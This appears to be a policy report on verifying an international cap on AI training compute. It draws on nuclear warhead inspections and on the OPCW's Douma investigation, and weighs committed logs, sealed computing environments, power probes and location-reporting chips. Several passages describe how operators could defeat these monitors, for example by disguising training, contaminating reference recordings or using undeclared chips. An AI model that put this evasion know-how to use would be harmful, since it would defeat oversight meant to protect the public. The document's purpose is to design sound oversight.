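Managed access, in which inspectors enter a secret site under agreed limits, can protect so much that the visit achieves little. Norway and Britain found this in December 2010, when they rehearsed an inspection at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) reports that British staff played a nuclear-armed country called Torland, and Norwegians played inspectors from Luvania who were preparing to monitor the dismantling of warheads. The hosts had orders to put security first and to respond to requests rather than volunteer information.

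The hosts gave the inspectors no building plans and would not discuss how the warhead containers were made. The inspectors therefore could not judge whether their seals would work, or find routes someone might use to remove material. Fire and explosives rules cut their time inside. The inspectors left unsure how the building fitted into the dismantling process.

The two governments were allies in a rehearsal, and real rivals would probably do worse. They concluded that the parties should agree on detailed procedures well before any visit, and that a host should ask why each fact is secret. For example, a host might reveal how it guards a building and then change the arrangements. An AI company could reveal and then change its alarm system, but it could not do the same with its training methods.

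Managed access has worked better at uranium centrifuge plants. In the early 1980s the countries that owned this technology agreed on a procedure with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear authority. Inspectors may ask to enter the centrifuge hall without advance notice. They walk an agreed route and look mainly at the pipes between the machines, because an operator who switched from making power-station fuel to making bomb material would normally have to rearrange those pipes. The operator must admit the inspectors within two hours, which is enough time to cover sensitive equipment but too little to rearrange the pipes.

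In a data centre, the operator could stop a forbidden training run and load something innocent well within two hours. The nearest equivalent to the pipes is the cabling. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow links could carry users' questions and the model's answers, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during training. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code, and an operator would struggle to rewire 100,000 chips before the inspectors arrived. The protection would weaken if developers learned to train large models over slow connections.

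Brazil tested the limits of managed access in 2004, when it screened off the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant in Resende and refused to let IAEA inspectors see them. Brazil said it was protecting its own design. Some outside analysts suspected that the screens hid foreign technology, and others worried that Iran would ask for the same treatment. Late that year the two sides compromised. Inspectors could see the pipes and valves around the centrifuges, but not the centrifuges themselves, and could still account for the uranium going in and out.

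The compromise let the agency check what the declared plant was producing. It was less helpful for judging what the plant could produce, because the design Brazil wanted to hide also determines how much uranium each machine can enrich. An AI body would face the same problem when calculating total compute, which depends partly on the share of the chips' speed in use (40 per cent in the running example). A developer may guard that figure because it shows how efficient its software is. A screen would not help, because the inspectors need the figure for their calculation.

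### Devices that show only pass or fail

An information barrier deals with such cases by measuring the secret and showing the inspector only an agreed result. The best-known design came from the Trilateral Initiative, in which Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked from 1996 to 2002 on placing material from nuclear weapons under permanent monitoring. Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the planners first looked for an instrument that could not pick up secrets. They found none, so they decided to let a sensitive instrument take full measurements behind a barrier.

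For plutonium, the barrier would check three things about a sealed container:

1. whether it held plutonium at all;
2. whether it held at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, which is true of the plutonium in both countries' weapons;
3. whether the amount was above an agreed minimum.

The inspectors would see only a pass or a fail. They would test enough containers to detect the loss of about 1 per cent of the stock, a loss that the planners thought could matter strategically.

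A pass would not show that the container held a warhead. The planners chose not to check this because doing so would have exposed more of the design. A state could also have put slightly more than the minimum in each container and kept the rest.

The working group reported in 2002 that it had found no technical obstacle. By then the Bush administration had withdrawn its support and Russia had lost interest. Scientists demonstrated a prototype in 2009, but the arrangement never went into use, so nobody knows how well it would have worked against a government trying to cheat.

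Britain and Norway began building a simpler barrier in 2007, a battery-powered unit made from ordinary commercial parts. It checks only the ratio between the two kinds of plutonium. They tried it on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, improved its accuracy, and tested it again in 2014 on samples of known composition. In 2015 they were still working out how to interpret a result when nobody could tell the inspectors what was in the container.

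Any such device must be certified, which assures the warhead's owner that it cannot reveal secrets, and authenticated, which assures the inspector that its readings are genuine. *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015) uses these standard terms.

Whoever supplies the device has an advantage. Most projects have concluded that the owner would supply it, which makes certification fairly easy and authentication extremely hard. The owner could hide a switch that turns every result into a pass, and the inspectors could not take the device away to look for one, because it would have handled secret measurements.

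Philippe and colleagues suggest reversing the roles. The inspectors would supply a device that can output only pass or fail. The owner would take custody of it, run the measurements while the inspectors watched, and record the results in a form that could not be changed later. The owner would then keep the device, take it apart, and release the results only after finding nothing wrong with it. A dishonest inspectorate could still cheat in one narrow way, by programming the device to answer a question that nobody had agreed to.

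### Comparing warheads without measuring them

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a way around the double trust problem by using equipment that never records the secret, so nobody has to trust the equipment to protect it. The idea comes from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

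The method resembles laying a photograph over its own negative. Suppose a country wants to show that 25 warheads are identical to one inspectors already accept as genuine.

1. In private, the owner prepares 26 sets of detectors. Each carries the negative image of a warhead, made with a beam of neutrons.
2. The inspectors decide at random which set to use with which warhead.
3. The owner places each warhead in front of its detectors, and the neutron beam passes through it.
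4. If the warhead matches the negative, the two images cancel out and every detector shows the same count. If it does not, part of an image remains.

The inspectors learn nothing from a uniform count because they knew in advance what it would be. An owner who slipped in one fake would have to prepare a negative of the fake and hope the inspectors paired the two. The chance of that is 1 in 26, so the inspectors would catch the fake 96 per cent of the time. The leftover image would also reveal something about the design, which gives the owner another reason not to cheat.

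Real measurements are noisy, so a mismatched pair might pass by accident. If that happens with probability β and there are n objects including the reference, the owner's best chance of getting away with it is

1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

With ten objects and β at 0.1, this comes to 19 per cent. Repeating the test lowers it.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tried the method at Princeton. Instead of warheads, they used two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium under a metal hood. Their seven detectors were glass tubes of gel in which neutrons make visible bubbles, so there were no electronics for either side to tamper with. They tested one arrangement that matched the reference and four that did not.

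| Object tested | Chance that a true match would look this different |
|---|---|
| Same arrangement | 47% |
| Left and right swapped | Practically zero |
| One steel cube added | Practically zero |
| One steel cube removed | Practically zero |
| One steel cube replaced by aluminium | 1.3% |

The system passed the true match and easily caught three of the fakes. The evidence against the fourth was weak, and it would have passed if the two sides had agreed to reject only results that a true match would produce less than 1 per cent of the time. Philippe and colleagues recommend repeated tests or a stricter criterion for differences this small.

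The experiment used one viewing angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. Princeton University (2016) listed other open questions, including whether it is safe to fire neutrons at a real warhead and how inspectors can obtain a genuine one for comparison. Inspectors might choose one from a deployed missile, because a country would be unlikely to arm a missile with a dummy. But the method shows only that objects are alike, so if the reference warhead is fake, identical fakes will pass.

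### Sealed records and spot checks

Researchers have adapted these ideas to AI in four main ways. All of them need more work before inspectors could rely on them against a determined government.

| Method | What it reveals | Whom both sides must trust | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed records with spot checks | The records that inspectors open | The maker of the logging software | The cryptography is routine, but checking records in secret is not |
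| Sealed computing environments | An agreed test result | The chip designer and whoever guards the machine | On sale, but vulnerable to physical attack |
| Power measurement | When the chips train, and roughly how | The maker of the probe | Laboratory tests on single chips |
| Chips that report or enforce limits | A rough location, or whether a limit held | The chip designer and factory | Location software exists, but tamper-proof monitoring does not |

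A commitment lets an operator lock in a record without revealing it. The operator adds a random number to the record, calculates the hash of the two together and hands over only the hash. Nobody can read the record from the hash, and the operator cannot later substitute a different record, because the hash would change. Both sides have to trust the formula that produces the hash. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) addresses this in a prototype for tracking warheads, which combines hash functions that different countries trust, including Russia's GOST standard.

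The proposal to check AI training this way goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Software built into each chip would stop it at random moments, copy the part of the model's weights in its memory, and store a hash of that copy where the operator could not alter it. The operator would keep the copy. Inspectors would later pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes. For each hash, the operator would have to supply a committed record of the training run that produced the weights. The two sides would then check the record by repeating parts of the run, without the inspectors seeing the data or the weights.

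The number of chips to inspect depends on how many took part in a forbidden run. Suppose a hidden run used a tenth of the chips at a site and each of those chips saved a copy every ten days on average. Over a month, a chip in the run has a 95 per cent chance of saving at least one copy, so a randomly chosen chip at the site holds evidence with probability q of about 0.095. The probability that at least one of n inspected chips holds evidence is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, which passes 90 per cent at 24 chips.

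Large runs are therefore much easier to catch than small ones. Shavit calculated that inspectors of an owner with 100,000 chips would have to check about 24,300 chips a year to catch a training run the size of GPT-3's, a 2020 model, but only about 770 to catch a run of 10²⁵ operations. Catching a run of that larger size anywhere among ten million chips would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the IAEA had in 2021.

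The scheme depends on the chip's maker, which may belong to a rival country, to write and sign the logging software. Shavit acknowledges that a maker could help an operator by leaving a way to switch off the logging. Many chips already sold also lack the necessary security features.

### Opening 300 records out of 10,000

Suppose the capped data centre divides its annual log into 10,000 segments and commits to each, and has to falsify 1 per cent of them to hide a violation. The inspectors then ask to see 300 segments chosen at random. The chance that they miss all 100 false segments is roughly 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 5 per cent. They therefore catch the violation about 95 per cent of the time while seeing 3 per cent of the records.

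The operator must not know which segments will be selected before it commits, and the inspectors should not be free to pick the ones they find most interesting. Each side can contribute a secret random number, and the sum of the two can determine the selection.

The result is very sensitive to how much the operator has to falsify.

| False segments, of 10,000 | Segments to open for a 95% chance | Records exposed |
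|---|---|---|
| 500 | About 60 | 0.6% |
| 100 | About 300 | 3% |
| 10 | About 2,600 | 26% |
| 1 | 9,500 | 95% |

A compute cap is easier to check this way because a large run leaves traces in many segments. The site's 876 million chip-hours a year come to 87,600 per segment. A company that recorded a run as stopped at 80 per cent of the cap but secretly finished it would use 139 million chip-hours, enough to fill almost 1,600 segments. Opening 18 segments would catch it 95 per cent of the time. A rule against using certain data would be far harder to check by this method, because a company might break it in a single afternoon.

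The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise every false segment they open. If they recognise only half, opening 300 segments catches the violation 78 per cent of the time. To recognise more, they would have to repeat the recorded work, which is slow.

Inspecting 3 per cent of the records can also reveal a larger share of the secrets, because the same training code may run in every segment and opening one could expose all of it. The operator should therefore open segments inside a sealed computing environment or a jointly checked data centre that sends inspectors only a pass or a fail.

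Even a perfect check of the log would miss unreported computers. If the company has another 50,000 chips in a warehouse, it can train its forbidden model on those chips, commit to 10,000 accurate segments from its declared site, and pass an inspection of every segment. Shavit therefore pairs the logs with tracking of chips from the few factories that make them. Commitments let the body collect less from declared sites, but it still needs just as much information to find undeclared ones.

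### Testing a model inside a sealed machine

In a safety test, the developer does not want to hand over the model's weights, and the testers do not want to hand over their questions, because the developer could train the model to answer them. Scher and Thiergart describe how the two sides could approve a test program and run it in a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that keeps its contents encrypted and unreadable even to the machine's owner. The weights and questions would go in encrypted, and only the result would come out.

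How much the test reveals depends on the form of result the two sides choose. A full set of answers could show a rival how the model behaves, and enough answers might help the rival train an imitation. A pass or fail on each agreed danger reveals much less, but it leaves the body little to re-examine if the test later turns out to have been badly designed.

Nvidia already sells AI chips with this feature, but its customers mostly want protection from other software or from a cloud company's staff. Inspectors have to assume that a government will take the machine apart. The TEE.fail attack showed how cheaply someone with physical access can extract the machine's keys. The machine should therefore be kept where neither side can reach it alone, so both sides still have to trust the guards.

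### Reading the power supply

A power probe sits outside the chip, so the operator cannot falsify its readings with software. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that these readings can be used to recognise disguised work better than Scher and Thiergart expected, at least for single chips.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power supply cables of an Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained 17 language models, answered questions with them, or did other work. Their software distinguished the three kinds of work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that had not been used to develop it. It could identify training mainly by the drop in power when the chip updates the weights.

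Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised the training in four ways, which slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. The software caught three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time without having seen them before. The fourth changed only a small part of the model and hid each brief update among ordinary answers. The software caught it only 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model, but this rose to at least 98 per cent after they added a rule for detecting the dip in power.

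An operator could invent a disguise that nobody has tested. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, therefore recorded only the permitted work and treated anything unlike it as suspicious. The method caught all 188 hidden bursts of training that the study scored, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate per chip, probes on all 100,000 chips at the capped site would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so the body would have to look for alarms that occurred on many chips at once.

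Like the warhead comparison, the method is weak because it depends on a genuine reference. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspectors record the permitted work, the probe learns to treat training as normal. In one of Kimpson's tests, 18 contaminated five-second windows among about 360 hid one form of training completely, and the inspectors got no warning. Inspectors would have to control what ran on the chip during the recording.

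Recognising training is also easier than measuring how much of it took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that the energy used per operation on an older Nvidia chip varied about 25-fold, mostly with the numerical precision used. In the worst case, a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times everything the chip could do at full speed. Under the tightest conditions the study considered, which included repeating the declared work, this fell to 0.059 times. If that held at the capped site, the company could still hide work equal to about 19 per cent of the cap in a year.

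Probes also collect more than inspectors need. Attackers have used similar measurements to recover the structure of models and even their weights. Gargiulo and Kulp took ten million readings a second, but their results hardly changed when they kept only one reading in 256. The body could build that reduction into the probe and never receive the finer detail.

A single meter for the whole building would be less intrusive still. Large training runs make power use rise and fall about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for this rhythm with two or more readings a second. Over a day of monitoring, their detector caught at least 87 per cent of runs that used the best disguise they found. But they simulated the power data, and other computing work with a similar rhythm also set off the detector.

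### Chips that report on their owners

The most ambitious proposals build inspection into the hardware. A secure processor next to each AI chip could compare the chip's memory with the declared work, or limit how many other chips it could connect to. An enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tried to open it. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. But in November 2026 Kimpson and colleagues wrote that tamper-resistant monitoring of this kind did not yet exist.

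A chip that can enforce a limit can also shut down its owner's work. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any such action, but a government would still have to believe that nobody could bypass the requirement.

China raised this fear publicly in 2025, though no treaty was in prospect. On 31 July its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors (hidden means of accessing or controlling a device) in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. The regulator published no technical evidence, but it cited American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to report their location, and said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remotely disabling chips was mature.

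Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A few days later, its chief security officer wrote that they had no kill switches either, and should not have any, because hackers would exploit them.

China had other reasons to make the accusation. It wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, and Washington had only just allowed H20 sales to resume. But the fear had some basis. A bill introduced in the US Congress that May would have required location checks on advanced chips sold abroad. In August, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put trackers in the packaging and servers of some AI server shipments to catch smugglers. The trackers were not in the chips themselves, but that would have done little to reassure a Chinese buyer.

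Nvidia had no convincing way to prove its denial. A modern chip has tens of billions of transistors, and its design is a trade secret. Baker and colleagues list checking a finished chip against its design as an unsolved research problem. So although both sides could check monitoring devices by opening a random sample, opening a sample of chips would do little to confirm or refute the denial.

In December 2025 Nvidia said it was preparing software that would let customers monitor their own chips, and Reuters reported that the software could also estimate which country a chip was in. Installing it would be optional, which makes it easier for buyers to accept but of little use against smugglers, who would not install it.

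Location checks of this kind reveal very little. A server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner. Several servers could therefore confirm that a chip was still in a region without revealing which building it was in. But if someone extracts the key, a computer in the region can reply in place of a chip that has been moved elsewhere.

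The body could run the timing servers itself, in several countries and with published software, so that no company or government received the answers first. China would still have to trust the American chip that held the key. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argued that secure and private methods of inspecting chips could reduce secrecy concerns to a level that states accepted in nuclear arms control. The H20 dispute suggests that the supplier's nationality also matters. Brazil could screen from view centrifuges that it had built itself, but a country that runs its rival's chips has to worry about the chips themselves before any inspector arrives. Power probes and limits on cabling would be easier first steps, because each side could build and examine the equipment without understanding everything inside the other's chips.

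## Impartial findings: the chemical weapons inspectors and Syria

Even when a device shows only pass or fail, somebody has to decide what counts as a pass. Members will accept the result only if they believe the verification body is impartial, meaning that it would use the same threshold and the same standard of evidence whichever state was accused.

Neutrality means taking no side in a dispute. A neutral mediator can decline to say which army broke a ceasefire, but an impartial inspector with good evidence has to say it, and the accused government will probably call the inspector partisan. Independence doesn't guarantee impartiality either, because a body that takes no orders from any government may still treat one leniently if its staff sympathise with it.

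The OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, repeatedly had to report that one side in Syria's civil war had broken the rules. The fiercest argument was over an April 2018 attack on Douma, a town near Damascus.

### Who could name a culprit

From 2014 the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission investigated whether anyone had used chemical weapons in Syria, but not who had used them. In 2015 a joint UN-OPCW team took on the task of identifying those responsible. It blamed the Syrian government for several attacks and the armed group Islamic State for others. In November 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate.

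The following June, OPCW members voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify culprits itself. Russia voted against. It has since argued that the Chemical Weapons Convention gives the OPCW no such power and that only the Security Council, where Russia has a veto, could grant it.

The Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019. It establishes facts to the standard of "reasonable grounds" to believe, which is lower than the proof a criminal court needs, and passes them to member states, the UN and investigators who prepare prosecutions. It is not a court and cannot make a final finding that a state broke the convention (OPCW, 2023).

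The team has blamed Islamic State as well as the government, concluding in February 2024 that the group had fired mustard gas at the town of Marea in 2015. That was an easy test of impartiality because no government defends Islamic State. Syria's complaint that rebels had used chemicals in Aleppo in November 2018 was a harder test. The Fact-Finding Mission reported in 2020 that it could not establish whether they had. To prove a double standard, a critic would have to show that the Aleppo evidence was as good as the evidence from Douma.

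### Douma and the report of 2019

On 7 April 2018, while government forces were retaking Douma from rebels, dozens of people died in an apartment block. A gas cylinder lay on its roof terrace, and another lay on a bed in a second building. A week later, before the inspectors had seen either building, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syria in response. The inspectors could not visit until about two weeks after the Douma attack, according to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Says Chlorine Used in Syria Attack*. By then residents had buried the dead, so the inspectors never examined a body.

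The Fact-Finding Mission published its final report on 1 March 2019. It found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon. It did not name a culprit because attribution was not part of the team's mandate, according to DW's *OPCW confirms chemical attack in Syria* (2019). The inspectors found no sign of the nerve agent that some parties to the conflict had alleged, according to The National's *Chlorine used in attack on Syria's Douma*. Russia rejected the report and said that the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue group, had staged the attack.

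The report did include engineering evidence from outside experts, who had concluded that the damage was consistent with cylinders falling from a height. Only the government and its allies were flying aircraft over Douma, so any reader could infer that the evidence implicated them.

### The inspectors who disagreed

In May 2019 a group of mainly British academics, the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, published a leaked OPCW document by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector who had worked in Douma. Henderson thought the damage to the cylinders did not match the damage to the buildings, and that an explosive shell might have made the hole in the roof. The document gave a "higher probability" that someone had placed both cylinders by hand. Since rebels had held the area, that would point to a staged attack.

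A second inspector's complaint became public that November. The inspector had objected in a June 2018 email that a draft of the interim report overstated the case for chlorine gas, omitted how small the measured traces were, and played down a mismatch between the victims' symptoms and chlorine poisoning. The version published in July no longer claimed that chlorine was the likely cause, so the objection had some effect. Leaked minutes also showed that toxicologists had told the team in June that the symptoms did not fit chlorine, but the final report did not mention their advice.

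Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's director-general, answered that Henderson's assessment concerned attribution and therefore belonged with the new team, which received a copy. This was a weak answer, because if the Fact-Finding Mission could publish the view that the cylinders had fallen, it could also have published the opposite view and explained why it disagreed.

The OPCW then commissioned an inquiry into the leak. In February 2020 the investigators reported that both inspectors had deliberately breached their duty of confidentiality. They added that Henderson had only assisted the Fact-Finding Mission, which he disputes, and that the second inspector had left the OPCW in August 2018, before most of the analysis. Arias said the two were "not whistle-blowers" and that the evidence did not support their views. But the inquiry had not retested the chemistry or the engineering, so it could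 not settle who was right.

### The finding of responsibility

On 27 January 2023 the Investigation and Identification Team concluded there were reasonable grounds to believe a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders. The helicopter had flown from Dumayr airbase and was under the control of the Tiger Forces, an elite army unit. The cylinder on the roof burst and killed 43 people, whom the investigators identified by name. The other leaked slowly and mildly affected the first people to reach it.

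The team reviewed more than 19,000 files, 66 witness statements and data on 70 samples. It also ran computer models and trials with dropped cylinders. Syria refused to let the team visit the buildings. The team followed up explanations suggested by Syria and other governments but found nothing concrete to support them.

Some of the complaints about the 2019 report came from outside the OPCW. The *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission*, from the group that later published Henderson's assessment, objected that the inspectors had not considered competing explanations and had combined all the witness testimony into one account. It also asked why they had held new interviews in October 2018, six months after the first ones, without explaining how they had found the witnesses.

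| Criticism | The OPCW's answer | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Someone placed the cylinders by hand | Outside experts in 2019, and drop trials and modelling by 2023, supported a fall | A fall is more likely, though the 2023 team never saw the buildings |
| The chlorine traces were too small to prove a gas attack | Laboratories searched their old data again and ran new tests, and the 2023 team checked the results against a staged scene | The criticism was fair to the 2018 draft but is much weaker against the 2023 report |
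| The victims' symptoms did not fit chlorine | The burst cylinder released very high concentrations inside a building | The answer is plausible, but the 2019 report should have disclosed the toxicologists' doubts |
| The inspectors considered no other explanation | The 2023 team examined staging and other ways of delivering the cylinders | The criticism is overstated, since the 2019 team had considered and rejected an explosion as the cause of the hole |
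| The report merged the witness accounts | The 2023 team reassessed the old statements and held its own interviews | The criticism is fair, because a merged account hides contradictions |

The critics have a stronger case about how the OPCW handled disagreement than about what happened in Douma. Anyone who claims the scene was staged has to explain 43 named dead, and neither dissenter offered a well-supported alternative cause. One question was how gas from a roof could have killed people in the basement as well as upstairs. Chlorine is heavier than air, so it would sink through the building. Arias addressed this question when he presented the findings to the Security Council. *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack*, from UN News, covers the briefing.

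The Council was a poor place to test the evidence. The record of that meeting, the UN Security Council's *The situation in the Middle East* (2023), shows one delegation urging the others not to question Santiago Oñate-Laborde, who had helped to write the report. France protested, but in October 2020 it had voted with Britain and the United States to stop José Bustani, a former head of the OPCW, from addressing the Council in support of the dissenters.

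### What has emerged since December 2024

Witnesses could speak more freely after Bashar al-Assad's government fell on 8 December 2024. Two doctors and a nurse who had treated victims in Douma told a French news agency that security officials had forced them to deny the attack (Abou Rahal, 2024, *Syrian medics say were coerced into false chemical attack testimony*). One said his interrogator's gun lay on the table, pointing towards him. When OPCW inspectors interviewed them at a Damascus hotel, the authorities made them record the conversations. Officials then sent them to The Hague, where they repeated the denial before OPCW members.

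The medics' accounts largely discredit the testimony that Russia and Syria presented in 2018. The medics don't explain how the cylinders reached the buildings, and they now live under a government of Assad's former enemies. But all three described similar pressure, and in 2018 they had obvious reasons to lie.

According to OPCW (2026), the new government let a member of the attribution team into Syria for the first time in February 2025. The team then had full access for an inquiry into an earlier attack, at Kafr Zeita in October 2016. The January report concludes that a helicopter under the Tiger Forces' control dropped at least one chlorine cylinder, which injured 35 named people. The investigators had Syrian documents this time, and outside experts who had never worked on the case. They also had the remains of the cylinder, which the OPCW had held since April 2017.

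The inquiry makes the Douma finding more credible, because investigators with much better access found the same method and the same unit. But it cannot replace a new examination of the Douma cylinders. In 2021 Assad's government told the OPCW that an air strike on a military site had destroyed both.

Inspectors have also learned how much Assad's government concealed. It had declared 26 chemical weapons locations, and the OPCW suspects there were about 100 more. In May 2026 inspectors reported dozens of undeclared munitions at several of these sites (Associated Press, 2026). Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* reports that the new government has handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. In August the OPCW confirmed the destruction of 42 undeclared bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era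 Chemical Weapons* (2026). The discoveries support the inspectors' long-standing doubts about Syria's declaration, but they are not direct evidence about Douma.

### Whether publishing the dissent would have helped

If the OPCW had let anyone who handled the evidence attach a signed technical objection to the final report, with the lead investigators' reply printed beside it, Henderson's view would have appeared in March 2019 with the reasons for rejecting it. Instead, it leaked two months later, and the OPCW looked as if it had something to hide.

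Russia would have quoted the objection anyway, and would have been unlikely to accept the main finding. The procedure would have been more useful to undecided governments. It would also have required the OPCW to explain why it preferred one group of experts to another.

Governments could abuse such a procedure by pressing their own nationals on the staff to dissent. An AI body could limit objections to specific measurements or calculations and ask randomly chosen outside experts to repeat any that could change the verdict. It would have to remove secret details before publication, which may be harder in a dispute about training code than in one about a hole in a roof.

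Recording dissent helps only if readers see it in time. The American intelligence estimate on Iraq of October 2002 included written objections from State Department analysts to its findings on the country's nuclear programme. The White House did not release these objections until July 2003, after the invasion.

### Pressure on the director

OPCW members unanimously re-elected the organisation's first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, in 2000. The United States later accused him of mismanagement and campaigned for his removal. Bustani believed the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there and might have weakened the case for war. On 22 April 2002 the members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

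In July 2003 the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment cases from many international bodies, ruled Bustani's dismissal unlawful. It reasoned that an organisation's head could not be independent if member states could remove him at will. The tribunal awarded Bustani his remaining pay and 50,000 euros in moral damages. By then the OPCW had a new director and the United States had invaded Iraq, so the ruling protected future directors more than it helped Bustani.

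A director can also have something to gain from governments. Rafael Grossi, who leads the IAEA, announced in October 2025 that he would run for UN Secretary-General. He said this would not compromise his work at the agency (Yeni Şafak's *IAEA chief Grossi announces candidacy for UN secretary-general post* (2025)). Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto a candidate. Grossi was reporting on Iran while one of the five, the United States, was bombing it.

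The General Assembly had already asked candidates for Secretary-General who held UN posts to consider suspending their work to avoid conflicts of interest, and the presidents of the Assembly and the Security Council repeated the request in November. PassBlue's *Grossi Holds On to His IAEA Job While Running for UN Boss* (2026) quotes Grossi's reply that he only had to "consider" it, had done so seriously, and had to stay because of the nature of his job. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, a rival candidate, said she would step down as head of the UN's trade agency.

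Ezequiel Jiménez Martínez, a researcher in international law, told PassBlue that Grossi could not remain neutral while running and would probably avoid angering Washington. A former senior UN official worried that Russia could threaten a veto if Grossi criticised its conduct at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine. Sam Daws, who once worked in the Secretary-General's office, called Grossi "quite a neutral, steady, international civil servant".

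Iran has accused IAEA chief Rafael Grossi of leaking its secrets, and it opposed his candidacy for UN Secretary-General because he had not condemned the strikes on its nuclear sites (Vilches Arguello, *Iran Opposes Grossi's UN Secretary-General Candidacy*, 2025). In September 2026 its foreign ministry accused him of undermining the agency's impartiality and neutrality, and complained that governments used its reports to build cases against other states (Dunya News, *Iran slams IAEA chief over alleged political interference as tensions escalate*, 2026). Governments could use any accurate report of a breach that way, so to show partiality Iran would need evidence that the agency had held it to a stricter standard than other countries.

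No public evidence shows that Grossi changed a finding to win votes, but he still has a conflict of interest because readers of his reports cannot rule out that he did. His candidacy had not ended by 4 December 2026, but it was in trouble. In the latest informal poll, on 30 November, he had seven votes in favour and eight against, including three from permanent members (ABC News, *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general*, 2026). A candidate needs nine votes and no veto (Farge and Brunnstrom, *Ecuador's Espinosa quits UN chief race as Nusseibeh gains ground*, 2026). The ballots are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether his work on Iran gained or lost him support.

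An AI treaty could easily avoid both problems by giving the director one fixed term, allowing dismissal only for misconduct proved before an outside panel, and forbidding the director to campaign for another international post while in office.

### One estimate, two reporting rules

Inspectors at the capped data centre will never measure a training run exactly. Suppose they estimate one at 1.04 × 10²⁷ operations, 4 per cent over the cap, with a standard error of 5 per cent. The excess is 0.8 standard errors. If the inspectors had no reason beforehand to expect one size over another, there is about a 79 per cent chance that the run exceeded the cap.

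Inspectors could report a breach whenever their best estimate is above the cap. Under this rule, they would find that the company broke the treaty. A stricter rule is to report a breach only when a run exactly at the cap would produce an estimate that high less than 5 per cent of the time. The threshold is then 1 + 1.645 × 0.05, or about 1.08 times the cap, and the inspectors would report the case as unresolved.

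| True size of the run, as a multiple of the cap | Chance of a reported breach, best-estimate rule | Chance of a reported breach, strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 (legal) | 34% | 2% |
| 1.04 | 79% | 20% |
| 1.10 | 98% | 64% |
| 1.20 | Over 99% | 99% |

The best-estimate rule would lead to false accusations against about a third of the companies that stopped 2 per cent short of the cap. The strict rule would miss most small breaches but almost no large ones. It suits a treaty whose members worry mainly about much larger models, since a run 4 per cent over the cap is unlikely to be much more dangerous than a legal one.

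Either rule can be impartial if the treaty fixes it in advance. If the director could choose the rule after seeing the estimate, the same 1.04 could be reported as a breach in China and an unresolved case in the United States, or the reverse. Because each report would look reasonable by itself, members would notice the bias only by comparing cases. The body should therefore publish every estimate with its margin of error, even when it finds no breach.

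The strict rule also lets operators benefit from keeping bad records. If poor logs doubled the standard error to 10 per cent, the threshold would rise to 1.16 times the cap. The treaty would therefore need to set a maximum margin and count any gap in the records against the operator. Even a standard error of 5 per cent is optimistic for now, because power readings could miss a lot of hidden work.

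An unresolved result should lead to more measurement. Five estimates averaging 1.04 would be enough to report a breach under the strict rule if their errors were independent. Repeating the same flawed method five times would not help, because its errors would recur.

### Whether inspectors should also assign blame

In Syria, inspectors could establish that people had died from chlorine without knowing who had released it. At a declared data centre, the inspectors already know the operator, so a finding that a run exceeded the cap largely identifies who ran it. They would still not know whether the government ordered the breach, tolerated it or was deceived by the company.

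An inspectorate that does not say who was responsible for an attack may keep better access, because the inspected state has less to fear from it. But the Fact-Finding Mission did not name a culprit in Douma, and Russia still made accusations against it because its engineering evidence pointed to an aircraft. If the body does not assign responsibility, the governments with the best intelligence will do so themselves, as the United States, Britain and France did within a week of the attack.

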